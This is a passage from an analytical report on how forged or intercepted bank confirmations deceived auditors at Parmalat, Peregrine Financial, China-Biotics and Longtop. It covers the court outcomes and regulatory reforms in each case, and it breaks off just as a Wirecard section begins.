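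The internal mail version has the best support, though that support is one hedged sentence in a magazine. It also fits the usual lesson most neatly, which is a reason to be careful with it. If it is true, the auditor gave up control of the request, and anyone with access to Parmalat's mailroom could have intercepted it and written the answer. In the third version, there was nothing to intercept, and the auditor accepted a document from an unspecified source. In all three versions, the bank had no chance to deny the account.

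How the reply reached Grant Thornton is even less clear. If someone at Parmalat handed it over, the auditor should have treated it as an ordinary company document. If it came by post in an envelope that looked like the bank's, the auditor had less reason to suspect it, but checking with the bank would still have exposed the forgery.

The forgery was simple. Just Food's *italy parmalat reported to be heading for bankruptcy*, citing Il Sole 24 Ore, reported that the forgers had apparently used a scanner to copy the bank's logo. Storelli, drawing on Tonna's testimony, lists a scanner, a computer and a printer as the equipment used. The forgers didn't need to break into the bank's systems or bribe its staff.

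By the executives' account, they forged documents every quarter as part of closing the books. Tonna and his colleagues estimated how much debt Bonlat had built up, and Luciano Del Soldato, who later became chief financial officer, worked out what results the group was supposed to report. The team then produced bank documents to match those figures.

Prosecutors accused Gianfranco Bocchi, an accountant at Parmalat, of faking bank account details. He told magistrates he had ignored a boss's order to "hammer his laptop", according to NBC News Clone's *Parmalat auditor grilled over lost money*. He later accepted a one-year sentence in a plea bargain.

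### The bank's answer in December 2003

The fraud began to unravel over another invented asset, Parmalat's stake in Epicurum, a Cayman Islands investment fund. Parmalat had created the fund to take over some of Bonlat's fictitious assets because they had become so large, according to Time's *How It All Went So Sour*. In autumn 2003 Deloitte refused to vouch for the value of the stake, about €500 million, and the Italian market regulator, Consob, demanded more information. Parmalat promised to cash in the stake, but on 8 December it announced that Epicurum couldn't pay and that Parmalat itself couldn't repay a bond that was falling due.

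Parmalat's share price collapsed on 11 December. According to Ferrarini and Giudici, Consob then asked Grant Thornton to find out whether the Bank of America account was real. Grant Thornton wrote to the bank, which replied that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the document of 6 March was false. Storelli describes the reply as a three-line fax. Grant Thornton said it immediately told Consob and the Italian prosecutors. Parmalat made the news public on 19 December, and a court declared it insolvent on 27 December.

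The sources disagree about when the bank answered. Storelli dates the fax to 9 December, but Parmalat gave the date as 17 December in a statement that the Taipei Times (2003) reported a few days later. 17 December seems much more likely. Storelli contradicts the earlier date later in the same article, where Grant Thornton asks the bank on 19 December. Ferrarini and Giudici also place Consob's request after the share price collapse, and a reply on 9 December would have come before that collapse. The 9 December date may come from a different event, a meeting that day at which Tanzi and his son discussed a buyout with a New York investment firm and the son admitted that most of the cash wasn't there.

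A Reuters report, which survives as NBC News Clone's *Bank of America aware of Parmalat's woes*, also supports the later date. It cites a judicial source who said that Bank of America's representative in Italy had a colleague telephone the New York office on 12 December to ask about the account, and learned the same day that it didn't exist. He probably wouldn't have needed to ask if the bank had sent its denial three days earlier.

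The phone call also shows that someone at the bank could have answered the question within a day, in March as well as in December. Parmalat kept borrowing in the months between. Storelli lists a €300 million private placement in June, a €420 million bond in July and a €350 million placement that Deutsche Bank announced in September. An honest reply in March might have stopped all three. They total €1.07 billion, although Parmalat bought back the June bonds a few months later.

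### Whether Grant Thornton's partners took part

The executives gave prosecutors a different account, about Lorenzo Penca, who chaired Grant Thornton's Italian firm, and Maurizio Bianchi, the partner in charge of the Bonlat audit. The events described so far fit the usual lesson, in which a careless auditor loses control of the confirmation channel and a dishonest client takes advantage.

Del Soldato claimed that Parmalat created Bonlat on the advice of Penca and Bianchi, the two partners who certified its accounts. Tonna and Bocchi also testified that the two men knew the company's true condition and repeatedly helped set up the schemes. The partners allegedly feared that, after the change of auditor in 1999, Deloitte would discover the fictitious assets in the older offshore companies, and so proposed moving those assets into a new company that Grant Thornton would go on auditing. Tonna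 added that Bianchi had helped create Epicurum. Police arrested both partners on 31 December 2003.

Penca had denied this a few days earlier. "If anything, it was we who were victims of grave fraud," he said in a statement quoted in the Taipei Times (2003). The firm insisted that it had only audited Parmalat and had never helped hide the company's real position. In January the international network expelled its Italian member, which renamed itself Italaudit.

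The testimony of three insiders is substantial evidence, but all three had taken part in the fraud and had an interest in spreading the blame. The surrounding facts don't settle whether Grant Thornton was complicit either. Parmalat would have wanted to keep Bonlat away from Deloitte whether Grant Thornton was complicit or merely easy to fool. Unsent confirmation requests could indicate laziness or guilty knowledge.

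The forged letter doesn't show whether Grant Thornton was deceived or complicit. Even if Penca and Bianchi knew about the fraud, they would have needed a letter in the file, because their junior staff, their colleagues in the network and Deloitte could all have asked what supported the figure.

When the network announced an internal investigation, a spokesperson admitted that it had no copies of the Bonlat audit papers, which might have helped. It had given its only set to the Italian investigators, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Parmalat* (2004).

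### How the cases ended

Kaplan's opinion of January 2009 includes an outline of what the plaintiffs alleged. It states that insiders at Parmalat and Grant Thornton's Italian firm "concocted a scheme" of misleading transactions, and that they moved these to Bonlat to keep them from the new auditors. Readers sometimes treat the opinion as a finding against the auditors, but Kaplan did not need to decide what Penca and Bianchi knew. The motion before him came from Deloitte's international organisation, its American firm and a former chief executive, and concerned whether they had to answer for the conduct of Deloitte's Italian firm.

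A second ruling, in September 2009, went in Grant Thornton's favour. Enrico Bondi, who ran Parmalat after the collapse, had sued Grant Thornton and Bank of America for allegedly helping the old managers loot the company. Courthouse News' *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed* reports that Kaplan dismissed three suits because Parmalat couldn't recover money for a fraud that its own executives had committed. Bondi argued that the company had been the executives' victim. Kaplan answered that the company had raised and spent millions of euros through the fraud, so the executives had been acting for it even if some of them also meant to steal from it. This reasoning would apply whether or not the auditors were guilty, so the ruling didn't clear Grant Thornton.

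That July, Bank of America settled a separate suit by Parmalat over the bank's own dealings with the company for $100 million, according to JURIST's *Parmalat and Bank of America reach $100 million settlement* (2009). The forged letter shows only that someone used the bank's name, whatever the merits of that suit.

Penca and Bianchi were due before the criminal court in Milan in January 2005. According to Ferrarini and Giudici, they faced a fast-track procedure that defendants typically request when they have little chance of acquittal and hope for a shorter sentence. This suggests that their position was weak, but doesn't establish that they were guilty.

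In June 2005 a Milan judge sentenced eleven Parmalat executives. Tonna received the longest term, two and a half years. In December 2008 a Milan court sentenced Tanzi to ten years and acquitted seven others, including three former Bank of America employees, according to JURIST's *Parmalat founder sentenced to 10 years for role in fraud scheme* (2008). Two years later a court convicted Tanzi and 14 other former executives of fraudulent bankruptcy and ordered them to repay the company €2 billion. JURIST's *Italy court acquits 4 big banks in Parmalat collapse case* (2011) reports that conviction and the acquittal of four banks the following April.

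The courts established that Parmalat's managers committed an enormous fraud. The American rulings leave open whether the auditors were accomplices.

### What control of the channel could have prevented

If Penca and Bianchi were honest, Parmalat is a strong case for the rule that auditors must control confirmations. An auditor who followed the rule would probably have learned in March 2003 what Grant Thornton learned in December. The bank was honest, had the right records, and answered correctly as soon as it received the question.

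If the two partners were accomplices, the rule would have achieved very little, because it depends on the auditor wanting to know the truth. An accomplice can skip the request, or accept a letter he knows is false, and then record that he followed the procedure.

This limit matters more as the channel improves. Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest auditor with a direct channel misses 2% of fictitious accounts, as in the earlier calculation, and that the auditor is an accomplice in 2% of the audits where an account is fictitious. Out of 10,000 fictitious accounts, honest auditors would check 9,800 and miss 196, while accomplices would pass the other 200. About half of the successful frauds would then involve the auditor, and tighter control of the post would not prevent any of those.

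Storelli suggests that a partner in a large firm might go along with a client because it may be his only major one, and losing it could cost him his job. The firm has a reputation to protect, but the partner may be willing to risk it. Once he has let one false statement through, exposing the next would also expose him. Making companies change auditors should help, because the new auditor has nothing to hide. Parmalat got around this by leaving Bonlat with its old auditor.

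A stronger threat of punishment might also have helped. Ferrarini and Giudici argue that Italian law on auditors' liability was stricter than American law, but so weakly enforced that auditors had little to fear.

Pressure from outside the audit firm exposed the forgery. Grant Thornton sent the query that revealed it, even though two of the firm's partners would soon be arrested. By then the regulator, Consob, was waiting for the answer, so a second forged letter would have been far riskier than the first. Consob didn't need to trust Grant Thornton very much, because it could have contacted the bank too.

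Deloitte was in a similar position for four years. Auditors elsewhere in its network had warned its Italian firm about transactions involving Bonlat, according to Storelli, but the Italian firm declined to investigate further and worried that Parmalat might drop it. Deloitte deserves some credit for its later stand on Epicurum, which set off the collapse. But the Bank of America account was eight times as large as the Epicurum stake of about €500 million, and Deloitte seems to have relied on Grant Thornton's word about the account when it could have asked the bank itself.

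## Peregrine Financial: confirmation requests mailed to a false address

Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker that traded as PFGBest, collapsed in July 2012 when regulators learned that about $215 million of its customers' money was missing. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, had hidden the shortfall for nearly 20 years. Peregrine is a better test than Parmalat of the rule that auditors must send their own confirmation requests, because Peregrine's auditor did send them. The outside auditor and the industry's regulator each mailed requests to an address they believed was the bank's, but it was a post office box that Wasendorf had opened.

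### An account that only the founder could see

Customers of a futures broker deposit money to secure their trades. American law requires the broker to keep this money in customer segregated accounts, apart from its own. Peregrine was supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal agency, and the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body. The NFA carried out most of the examinations, and Peregrine reported its customer balances to it every day.

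A routine audit in 1993 raised questions about how Peregrine handled customer funds, according to farmdoc daily (2014), a University of Illinois publication. Regulators later ordered the firm to raise more capital, and it turned to falsification instead.

Wasendorf's method depended on nobody else at Peregrine seeing the real statements for its main customer account at U.S. Bank in Cedar Falls, Iowa. In his signed confession, which Fox (2012) quotes in *Confirmation.com's Role Uncovering the PFGBest Fraud*, he wrote that the bank's statements came directly to him. He made a counterfeit within a few hours and gave it to the accounting department. He was also the only person at the firm with online access to the account.

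The gap was enormous by the end. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2012) compares Peregrine's records with the money in the account on three dates:

| Date | Peregrine's records | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2010 | About $207 million | Under $10 million |
| 30 March 2011 | About $218 million | Under $10 million |
| 9 July 2012 | About $225 million | About $5 million |

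Wasendorf also tried to control how the bank handled inquiries about the account. The fullest account of this is a federal court order in the CFTC's later case against the bank, *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. US Bank, NA*. The order, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa, sets out facts that neither side contested. In January 2008 Wasendorf told the bank not to allow any balance confirmations on the account. In October 2009 he asked it to direct all inquiries to two named bankers, and he repeatedly asked the bank to tell him if anyone had questions. One of the bankers, Hope Timmerman, testified that he was more persistent about this than other clients, but she never asked him why.

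The bank also had a chance to notice the false balance. The CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013) alleges that a banker there reviewed a Peregrine financial statement from August 2004 that listed the account's balance as $90 million, although the account never held more than $54 million.

### P.O. Box 706

Wasendorf opened the post office box once auditors and regulators began mailing confirmation forms to banks, according to his confession, as posted on the blog FraudBytes (2012). He first put it in the name of Firstar, which held the account before U.S. Bank, and later changed the name. He then forged a bank statement that gave P.O. Box 706, Cedar Falls, as the bank's address. When a request arrived, he filled in "the amount I needed to show" (quoted in MPR News' *Prosecutor*, 2012) and sent the form back.

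MPR News and Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012) both date the box to 2006. That date is hard to reconcile with the confession, because Firstar had merged into U.S. Bank's parent company in 2001, and nobody would have had much reason to open a box in its name five years later. The box was probably opened before 2006.

The NFA took the address from another forgery. Its president told a Senate committee that staff had mailed the 2010 and 2011 requests to the post office box shown on a purported acknowledgement letter, the document in which a bank accepts that the money belongs to the broker's customers (Roth, 2012, *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*). He added that banks often use post office boxes for confirmation requests to manage the volume of paper. That fairly answers the criticism that the address looked odd, but if a false address looks the same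 as a genuine one, the auditor has more reason to check it with the bank.

The outside auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, gave up more control over the confirmation request. According to a CFTC release (2013), Peregrine's accounting staff prepared the request, decided who should receive it, and handed it to her with an envelope, which she then mailed. Wasendorf received it, forged a bank employee's signature, and confirmed the false balance.

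The accounting staff were probably honest. The court found that Wasendorf had concealed the fraud from his associates, and the staff had seen only his counterfeit statements, so they would have taken the bank's address from those. An auditor could have correctly judged the staff trustworthy and still received a false address from them, so auditors have to ask where an address originally came from, as well as who passed it on.

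An auditor who sends a confirmation request doesn't control the process if the audited party chose the address. At Peregrine, the address came from Wasendorf, whether it appeared on a bank statement, a letter or an envelope. Comparing their records wouldn't have helped the NFA and the auditor, because they would have found the same address and replies from the same forger.

The bank's address was easy to find without relying on Peregrine, because U.S. Bank had a branch in the town. The branch might not have answered a letter, given Wasendorf's ban on confirmations, and the bankers might have told him about it. But a refusal would also have been informative, because a broker has no obvious honest reason to stop its bank from confirming that customers' money is there. In 2011, the bank did answer despite the ban.

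### The true reply of May 2011

Shortly after the collapse, the Wall Street Journal reported that the NFA had received a true balance in early 2011, in a passage quoted in *PFGBest Update*, a blog post by the futures broker RCM Alternatives. The newspaper's unnamed source said the first response showed less than $10 million, and that a fax showing more than $200 million arrived a few days later.

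The court order confirms the substance of this account and corrects some details. Peregrine's compliance officer, who knew nothing of the fraud, asked Timmerman to email the NFA a completed form. Timmerman did so on Friday, 13 May 2011, giving the balance as $7,181,336.36. Wasendorf found out from Timmerman or the compliance officer, told Timmerman there had been a mistake, and got a copy of the form from her. The next business day he sent the NFA a "corrected" version with her forged signature and a balance of $218,650,550.96, about thirty times the true one. The NFA accepted it without question or further investigation.

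Timmerman completed and returned a form that gave P.O. Box 706 as her own bank's address, although she was the person in the exchange best placed to recognise that the address was false.

Roth did not mention this reply when he testified in August 2012. He told the senators only that the balances on the 2010 and 2011 confirmations were inflated, which was true of the forged replacement. Berkeley Research Group (BRG), a consulting firm that the NFA hired to review its audits, described what had happened inside the NFA. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013) summarizes BRG's account. The supervisor in the field never compared the bank's reply with Peregrine's own documents, and the junior auditor who assembled the paperwork accepted the corrected copy and assumed that the supervisor would deal with it.

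AS 2310 didn't exist yet, but the same logic of confirmation applied to the NFA staff's work. The first reply was an exception of $211 million. The second didn't cancel it, because a later document doesn't automatically override an earlier one, and the broker had the most to gain from the change. The staff should have kept both forms, told somebody senior, and compared how each had arrived. They should then have phoned the bank on a number they had found themselves, and asked Timmerman and one of her superiors which figure was right and how the bank had got the other one wrong.

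There could have been an innocent explanation. Until June 2009 the bank had invested money from the account in short-term securities deals through a subaccount, so someone who read only the main balance might have reported too low a figure. But an examiner would have had to ask the bank about this, and by 2011 the bank would have said that the arrangement had ended.

A rough calculation with invented rates shows how much the pair of replies should have worried an examiner. Suppose one broker in 1,000 is faking its balance. At an honest broker, the bank reports a figure that is far too low and then corrects it in one examination in 1,000. At a fraudulent broker, a true reply reaches the examiner and the fraudster then replaces it in 25 examinations in 1,000. Seeing both replies then raises the chance of fraud from 0.1% to about 2.4%. A clerical error is still much more likely, which may be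 why the correction satisfied everyone. But a chance of about one in forty that $211 million is missing easily justifies a telephone call.

Catching Wasendorf in May 2011 would have spared the customers who deposited money over the next fourteen months, but most of the damage was already done. The gap between reported and real balances was about $211 million then and about $220 million by July 2012. A correctly addressed confirmation request in the 1990s would have prevented far more of the loss.

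### How electronic confirmation ended the fraud

In 2012 the NFA began to replace posted forms with requests through Confirmation.com, an electronic platform that reaches the bank without using an address from the broker. Roth's testimony gives most of the dates:

- Mid-June 2012: The NFA started its examination of Peregrine, and during it told staff about the new method.
- About 1 July: The NFA sent Wasendorf the authorisation that the firm had to give before the bank could answer.
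- Sunday, 8 July: Wasendorf gave the authorisation.
- 9 July: He attempted suicide and left a signed confession. The NFA told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put its manager on the telephone, and the manager said that the account held about $5 million.
- 10 July: The CFTC sued, and Peregrine filed for bankruptcy.

The police arrested him on 13 July, as CNNMoney's *PFG founder Wasendorf arrested in fraud case* (2012) reported at the time.

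The better-known version comes from Brian Fox, who founded Confirmation.com and was selling the service. Fox wrote in his slides that Wasendorf resisted "for months", and Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud* repeated the claim. By Roth's dates, Wasendorf could have resisted for about three weeks, only one of them after he had the form. Fortune, citing Fox, reports that the NFA pressed hard "in the weeks" before the suicide attempt. Fox also says that the NFA told all its brokers about the change after another futures broker, MF Global, failed in late 2011. If so, he may be counting the months from that general notice, and there is little evidence of a long private struggle over the form.

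The two accounts also differ on how the NFA learned the true balance. According to Fox, electronic confirmations began arriving within 24 hours of the authorisation and showed about $6 million at 31 December 2011, against a reported $220 million. Roth mentions only the manager's telephone call. Both could be right, since the figures are for different dates. But Wasendorf had written his confession without waiting for the regulators to confront him with the bank's answer. The new method seems to have worked mainly because he expected the bank to receive the question and knew he couldn't intercept it. The NFA could have made the telephone call in any earlier year, because it needed no new technology.

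The NFA's chairman, Chris Hehmeyer, argued that its insistence on the authorisation had stopped the fraud. RCM Alternatives disputed that the NFA deserved the credit, because an NFA director had told BRG that after 2008 Bank of America announced it would no longer accept paper confirmations. On this view, the banks had forced the change on the NFA. That goes a little too far, because Bank of America could refuse paper only for its own accounts, and the NFA was still posting forms to "U.S. Bank" in 2010 and 2011. The NFA deserves credit for extending the method to Peregrine, but it was slow to do so.

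### Penalties and findings

Wasendorf pleaded guilty to embezzling $215.5 million from more than 13,000 customers, though the CFTC says he defrauded more than 24,000. He was sentenced to fifty years in prison. The CFTC dates the sentencing to 23 January 2013, but the court's record gives 31 January. WFAE's *Disgraced Financier Faces Lengthy Prison Sentence* (2013), published on 31 January, also reported that he was about to learn his sentence.

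Veraja-Snelling settled with the CFTC in August 2013. The CFTC permanently barred her from practising before it, and she gave up her fee for the 2011 audit. It found that she lacked the expertise to audit a futures broker and had missed that Wasendorf alone controlled the customer account. Missing his sole control may matter more than mailing the confirmation request to a false address. An auditor who knew that one man received every statement, and that nobody else could view the account online, would have had a strong reason to distrust any bank address the firm supplied.

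The NFA's auditors missed it as well. BRG wrote, as quoted in Finance Magnates' *NFA Responds to Forex Magnates About BRG Report*, that some of them didn't know that only Wasendorf had access to the original statements, and that some learned only in 2012 that Peregrine's outside auditor was a one-person firm. One interviewee called the audits "essentially a paper exercise". Of the 23 NFA staff who audited Peregrine between 1995 and 2012, 18 had come straight from college.

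The NFA's leaders read the review more favorably. They quoted its finding that the audits were competent and that Wasendorf's forgeries were convincing, and said that no whistleblower had come forward. But Fox's slides list an anonymous tip in 2009 asking the NFA to check Peregrine's bank account information. The slides give no source for the tip, so it is hard to say who is right. The NFA's senior managers kept their jobs, and four of them received no bonus for the year.

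### What the regulators changed

The NFA and CME, the Chicago exchange group, responded first by electronically confirming every customer segregated bank account of the NFA's member brokers, to check for another fraud like Peregrine's. Roth expected them to finish within about a week of his testimony on 1 August 2012.

He also described a rule, then awaiting his board's approval, that would make brokers give their regulator view-only online access to these accounts. The regulator could then check a balance on any day without warning a dishonest owner first.

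In the next step, every bank holding customer money would report its balances to the NFA daily, and a program would compare them with the broker's own daily reports. Transfers in progress would cause small differences, but any material discrepancy would trigger an immediate alert. The program would have flagged Peregrine on the first day it ran, because the broker would have reported about $225 million and the bank about $5 million. The forged correction of 2011 would also have been useless, since Wasendorf would have had to replace the bank's figure every day.

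In January 2013 the National Futures Association (2013) accepted all 21 of BRG's recommendations, which included more testing of brokers' internal controls. The CFTC amended its rules on customer funds that November. According to the CFTC (2015), U.S. Bank had no policies or training for these accounts before July 2012 but introduced some afterwards.

Some of the other reforms would have done little to stop Wasendorf. One requires a senior financial officer to approve any payment that cuts a broker's excess customer funds by a quarter in a day. Wasendorf could have approved his own withdrawals, and the excess existed only in his forged reports.

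A daily balance can also leave out claims on the money. In August 2011 Peregrine guaranteed a $6.4 million loan from U.S. Bank to Wasendorf's construction company, and the guarantee gave the bank a security interest in Peregrine's property. The CFTC argued that the security interest covered the customer account. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa held that the evidence could support either side and left the question for trial.

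## China-Biotics and Longtop: a fake bank website and false answers from bank staff

In 2011, the auditors of two Chinese companies listed in the United States came to doubt information that had seemed to come directly from the companies' banks. BDO, which audited the probiotics maker China-Biotics, suspected that what was supposed to be the bank's website was a fake. Deloitte's Chinese firm, which audited Longtop Financial Technologies, learned that replies that appeared to come from the company's banks were false, and commentators blamed corrupt bankers. An auditor can expose an imitation bank by checking its identity, but that check doesn't detect false answers from a real bank employee.

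### The website China-Biotics showed its auditor

China-Biotics had an unusual amount of cash. Citron Research, a firm run by the investor Andrew Left, attacked its accounts in 2011. One commentator then pointed out that 54% of China-Biotics' assets were in cash, so the test would be whether the auditors could confirm that cash. He recalled this in a column for Fortune China (2013).

BDO resigned on 22 June 2011, and the company had to tell investors why. China-Biotics' *Form 8-K* (2011), dated the following day, lists four irregularities that BDO had raised in a letter of 10 June:

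- On a sales contract, the buyer's chop (the official seal that serves as a signature) belonged to a different company from the one named as the buyer.
- When BDO reviewed the company's bank account through the company's e-banking system, on the company's computer, the company directed it to "a suspected fake website for the bank".
- A bank advice, meaning a notice from the bank about a transaction, recorded some of the company's interest income and contained arithmetic errors. Management blamed the bank's clerks and later replaced it with a "corrected" advice.
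- The same advice used an interest rate that differed from the one the People's Bank of China, the central bank, had announced for that deposit period.

The company supplied the computer and the e-banking system, and told BDO which site to open. BDO didn't describe how the suspected fake worked, but there are easy ways to set one up. The simplest is a link to an address that resembles the bank's. Someone who controls the computer can also change its settings so that the bank's correct address opens a different site, and install a security certificate that stops the browser from warning about it. An auditor who typed the correct address would then still see the fake site, with a padlock symbol beside the address.

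China-Biotics also left out what made BDO suspicious of the site. The interest rate may have contributed, because BDO could check it without the company's help. In an invented example, a company claims to have had $100 million on deposit for 90 days and shows a bank notice for $125,000 of interest, which is a rate of 0.5% a year. If the announced rate was 0.4%, the bank should have paid $100,000, and the auditor has to question whether the bank wrote the notice.

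BDO had reason to expect the two rates to match because the company had shown it an undated deposit agreement that referred to the central bank's rate. But comparing the rates only catches careless forgers. Someone who looked up the announced rate first could put it on a notice for a deposit that didn't exist.

The NFA had accepted Wasendorf's "corrected" form a month earlier, but BDO included the "corrected" advice in its list of irregularities.

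BDO concluded that the irregularities were probably illegal acts and that the company's board and audit committee hadn't taken timely and appropriate action. BDO resigned, and the chief financial officer resigned the next day.

Later accounts are more certain about the website than BDO was. Investors who sued claimed that the company had created the site to mislead its auditor, according to *China-Biotics Duped Investors With Fake Bank Statements and Contracts, Class Claims* (2012). The Fortune China column calls it a fake bank website, without "suspected". In the company's summary, BDO only suspects that the site was fake and doesn't identify who built it. The contract with the wrong seal and the replaced bank notice make it hard to believe that criminals fooled the company's own staff with a phishing site, but BDO didn't claim to have ruled this out.

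### The SEC's case over late reports

The SEC didn't test the allegation about the website in its case against China-Biotics. On 7 October 2011 the SEC (2011) suspended trading in China-Biotics shares for two weeks because the company had filed no periodic reports since February. The agency opened a proceeding the same day with its *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings and Notice of Hearing* (2011). SEC judge Carol Fox Foelak revoked the registration of the company's securities in February 2012.

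The case was still connected to the website. China-Biotics couldn't file its reports without audited accounts, which it couldn't produce because BDO had resigned and had not been replaced. In the SEC's *In the Matter of China-Biotics, Inc* (2012), Foelak noted that a company can break the reporting rules without intending to deceive. The SEC could therefore act against the company without proving that the site was fake, which would probably have required evidence from the bank and from the computer in Shanghai. This was a sensible way to protect investors quickly, but the case didn't examine the facts about the website.

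China-Biotics appealed. By the hearing in October 2013 it had a new auditor, and its lawyer told the commissioners that it had filed all the missing reports. The case was only about the late filings, and Sarah Lynch of Reuters reported that neither the accounting nor the suspected fake website came up at the hearing. According to the SEC's *Open Meeting Agenda* (2013), the likely issues included whether revocation was in the public interest.

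The new accounts may have been weak evidence about the cash. The new auditor was Weinberg, a small Florida firm, and PCAOB inspectors had found very serious deficiencies in four of the five Weinberg audits they examined, according to the Fortune China column.

### Longtop's second round of confirmations

Longtop, based in Xiamen, made software for Chinese financial companies (Fox Business, *China's Longtop gets Wells notice from SEC*, 2011). Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank advised it on its 2007 New York listing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Longtop auditor Deloitte resigns*. Deloitte had approved its accounts for six years running and was apparently close to approving them for a seventh, according to RealClearMarkets' *Chinese Frauds Fooled Even Big Investors* (2011).

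Deloitte described what happened next in its resignation letter to Longtop's audit committee, which Going Concern's *Based on This Letter, You May Get the Impression That Deloitte Staff* reproduces in full. Deloitte already had confirmation replies for the year to March 2011 when it decided to make follow-up visits to certain banks. It did not explain in the letter what prompted the visits.

During the visits, bank staff told Deloitte that they had no record of certain transactions. They reported deposits that differed significantly from the earlier replies and from Longtop's books, and significant loans that appeared in neither. Deloitte also heard that earlier replies were false. A difference in a deposit alone might be innocent, but the unrecorded loans make that much harder to believe.

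On 17 May Deloitte started a formal second round of confirmations. Longtop's officials, including its chief operating officer, stopped it within hours. By Deloitte's account, the company called banks and claimed that Deloitte wasn't its auditor. Longtop's staff seized confirmation documents at the banks. They also threatened to stop Deloitte's people from leaving the company's offices unless they left the audit files behind, and took some of the working papers.

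Three days later Longtop's chairman, Jia Xiao Gong, called a senior Deloitte partner. According to the letter, he said there had been "fake revenue in the past", and therefore fake cash on the books. Invented sales had led to invented cash at Parmalat too. The partner asked how much was false and for how long, and Jia didn't answer. When asked who was involved, he said "senior management".

Deloitte is the only source for this conversation, and it had an interest in looking diligent after six clean opinions. But it sent the letter to Longtop's own audit committee, which could dispute it, and Longtop passed it on to the SEC on 23 May, the day after Deloitte resigned. The interference is also strong evidence on its own, because a company that has the cash gains nothing by stopping its banks from confirming it.

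The New York Stock Exchange delisted Longtop on 29 August, according to White & Case's *Federal Court Sides with SEC*.

### Whether bank employees lied

Deloitte didn't identify who had produced the false replies. The claim that bankers colluded comes from press commentary. The RealClearMarkets article describes "a tale of corrupt bankers" and infers that Deloitte had gone to bank headquarters for the second round instead of the local branches that had verified the cash before. It qualifies both points with "appears". A passage quoted by the news site China Digital Times is more definite, saying that Deloitte got its confirmations directly from the banks but "the confirmations were lies." The two passages seem to come from the same newspaper column, so they probably count as one source.

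Deloitte mentioned neither branches nor headquarters in its letter, and its account fits at least three explanations. A bank employee may have signed a figure he knew was false. Someone at Longtop may have intercepted the requests and answered them, as Wasendorf did at Peregrine. Or Longtop staff may have swapped the forms at the bank without help from any bank employee, which is conceivable since they seized documents there in May.

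Collusion by bank staff is plausible, but the letter doesn't establish it. Longtop reacted so fast on 17 May that an accomplice at a bank may have warned it, but it may simply have known about the requests because it had to authorise them. The telephone calls suggest that some of the bank staff were honest, since Longtop had no reason to claim to an accomplice that Deloitte wasn't its auditor. A few corrupt employees among honest colleagues would fit all of this.

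Deloitte's working papers might help, because they should show where it sent the first requests and how the replies came back. The SEC subpoenaed them on 27 May 2011 and sued that September when Deloitte's Chinese firm didn't comply. The SEC and the firm jointly asked the court to dismiss the case in 2014. A lawsuit against the firm by Longtop's investors didn't resolve the question either. According to the law firm Orrick, a judge dismissed it in April 2013 because the investors hadn't adequately alleged that the auditor had made a misstatement or had the required state of mind.

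### An imitation and an untruthful endpoint

The endpoint of a confirmation channel is the person or system that answers the auditor's question. If BDO was right, the endpoint at China-Biotics was a fake bank website. The real bank presumably had accurate records and no part in the deception, so BDO needed to find out whether it had reached the bank at all.

Authentication means checking who is at the other end. It works because the real bank can do things an imitator can't, such as answering at an address the auditor found in an independent source or signing a message with a cryptographic key that only the bank holds.

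If the commentators were right, the endpoint at Longtop would have passed every test of this kind. The letterhead, the address and the employee would all have been real, and only the figure was false. Encryption would have protected the false figure from tampering on its way to Deloitte. A digital signature would have proved that it came from the bank, which might have made Deloitte trust it more. (The signature would still have some value afterwards, because it would make it harder for the employee to deny sending the reply.)

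An auditor who has only the false reply can't tell which kind of endpoint produced it, and may need to guard against both.

### Remedies and their limits

BDO could have opened the bank's website using its own computer and internet connection, at an address it found without the company's help, which would probably have exposed an imitation. With a login issued by the bank, BDO would also have met the condition the PCAOB now sets for treating online access as equivalent to confirmation. These steps would not have stopped a bank employee from signing a false letter, but they might have helped at Longtop if the false replies really came from a fake address.

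Auditors can guard against false answers from a bank branch by asking the bank's head office instead. A branch employee who takes a bribe can write a false letter, but usually can't control what head office sees in the bank's central records. This safeguard fails if head office forwards the question to the branch, or if the employee has put false entries into the bank's ledger, because head office will repeat them without knowing they are false.

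Suppose, again with invented figures, that auditors receive clean replies for 100 accounts that don't exist, 80 from fake banks and 20 from lying employees at real banks.

| Check | False replies that survive |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Authentication that catches 95% of imitations | 24 |
| Perfect authentication | 20 |
| Perfect authentication, plus head office, where the liar can influence a quarter of the answers | 5 |
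| Perfect authentication, plus head office, which always forwards the question to the liar | 20 |

The auditor can improve on 20 only by asking someone the liar doesn't control.

Visiting the banks seems to have been the most effective step at Longtop. On a visit, an auditor can talk to people other than the one who signed the reply, and ask to see the transactions behind a balance or about loans that the form may not have covered. But the auditor can still meet the wrong person, and a visit can alert the company. Longtop's staff seized documents inside a bank, so it would be safer for auditors to go unannounced and without anyone from the company.

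Visits are also slow, and the accounts of dozens of US-listed Chinese companies were in doubt at the time, according to *Auditors in China burned by cash balance scandals* (Aubin, 2011). The article also reported that experts wanted banks to answer electronically. An electronic platform can authenticate the bank, but it protects against a lying employee only if the figure comes from records the employee can't change.

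An auditor can also compare the bank's answer with a record held by someone else. BDO did a version of this with the central bank's interest rate. For a company like Longtop, the auditor could pick some large payments that customers had supposedly made into the account, and ask those customers for evidence from their own banks that the money had left. The fraudster would then need accomplices among the customers or at their banks.

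A second record helps only if it has a separate origin, unlike the "corrected" advice that China-Biotics gave BDO. Even an honest holder of a second record usually has only part of the information. A customer's bank can show that $5 million went to Longtop in March, but it can't show whether the money was still there at the end of the year.

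## Wirecard: balances confirmed by a trustee

On 22 June 2020 Wirecard, a German payments company, announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, according to ESMA, the European Union's financial markets regulator. In an escrow account, a third party holds money until agreed conditions are met. Wirecard said its accounts were at banks in Asia, and for years its auditor, EY, accepted letters about the balances from a trustee in Singapore. If the money had existed, the trustee's bank would have held the ledger showing it, and the trustee could only have passed on what the bank told it.

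### Why there was a trustee

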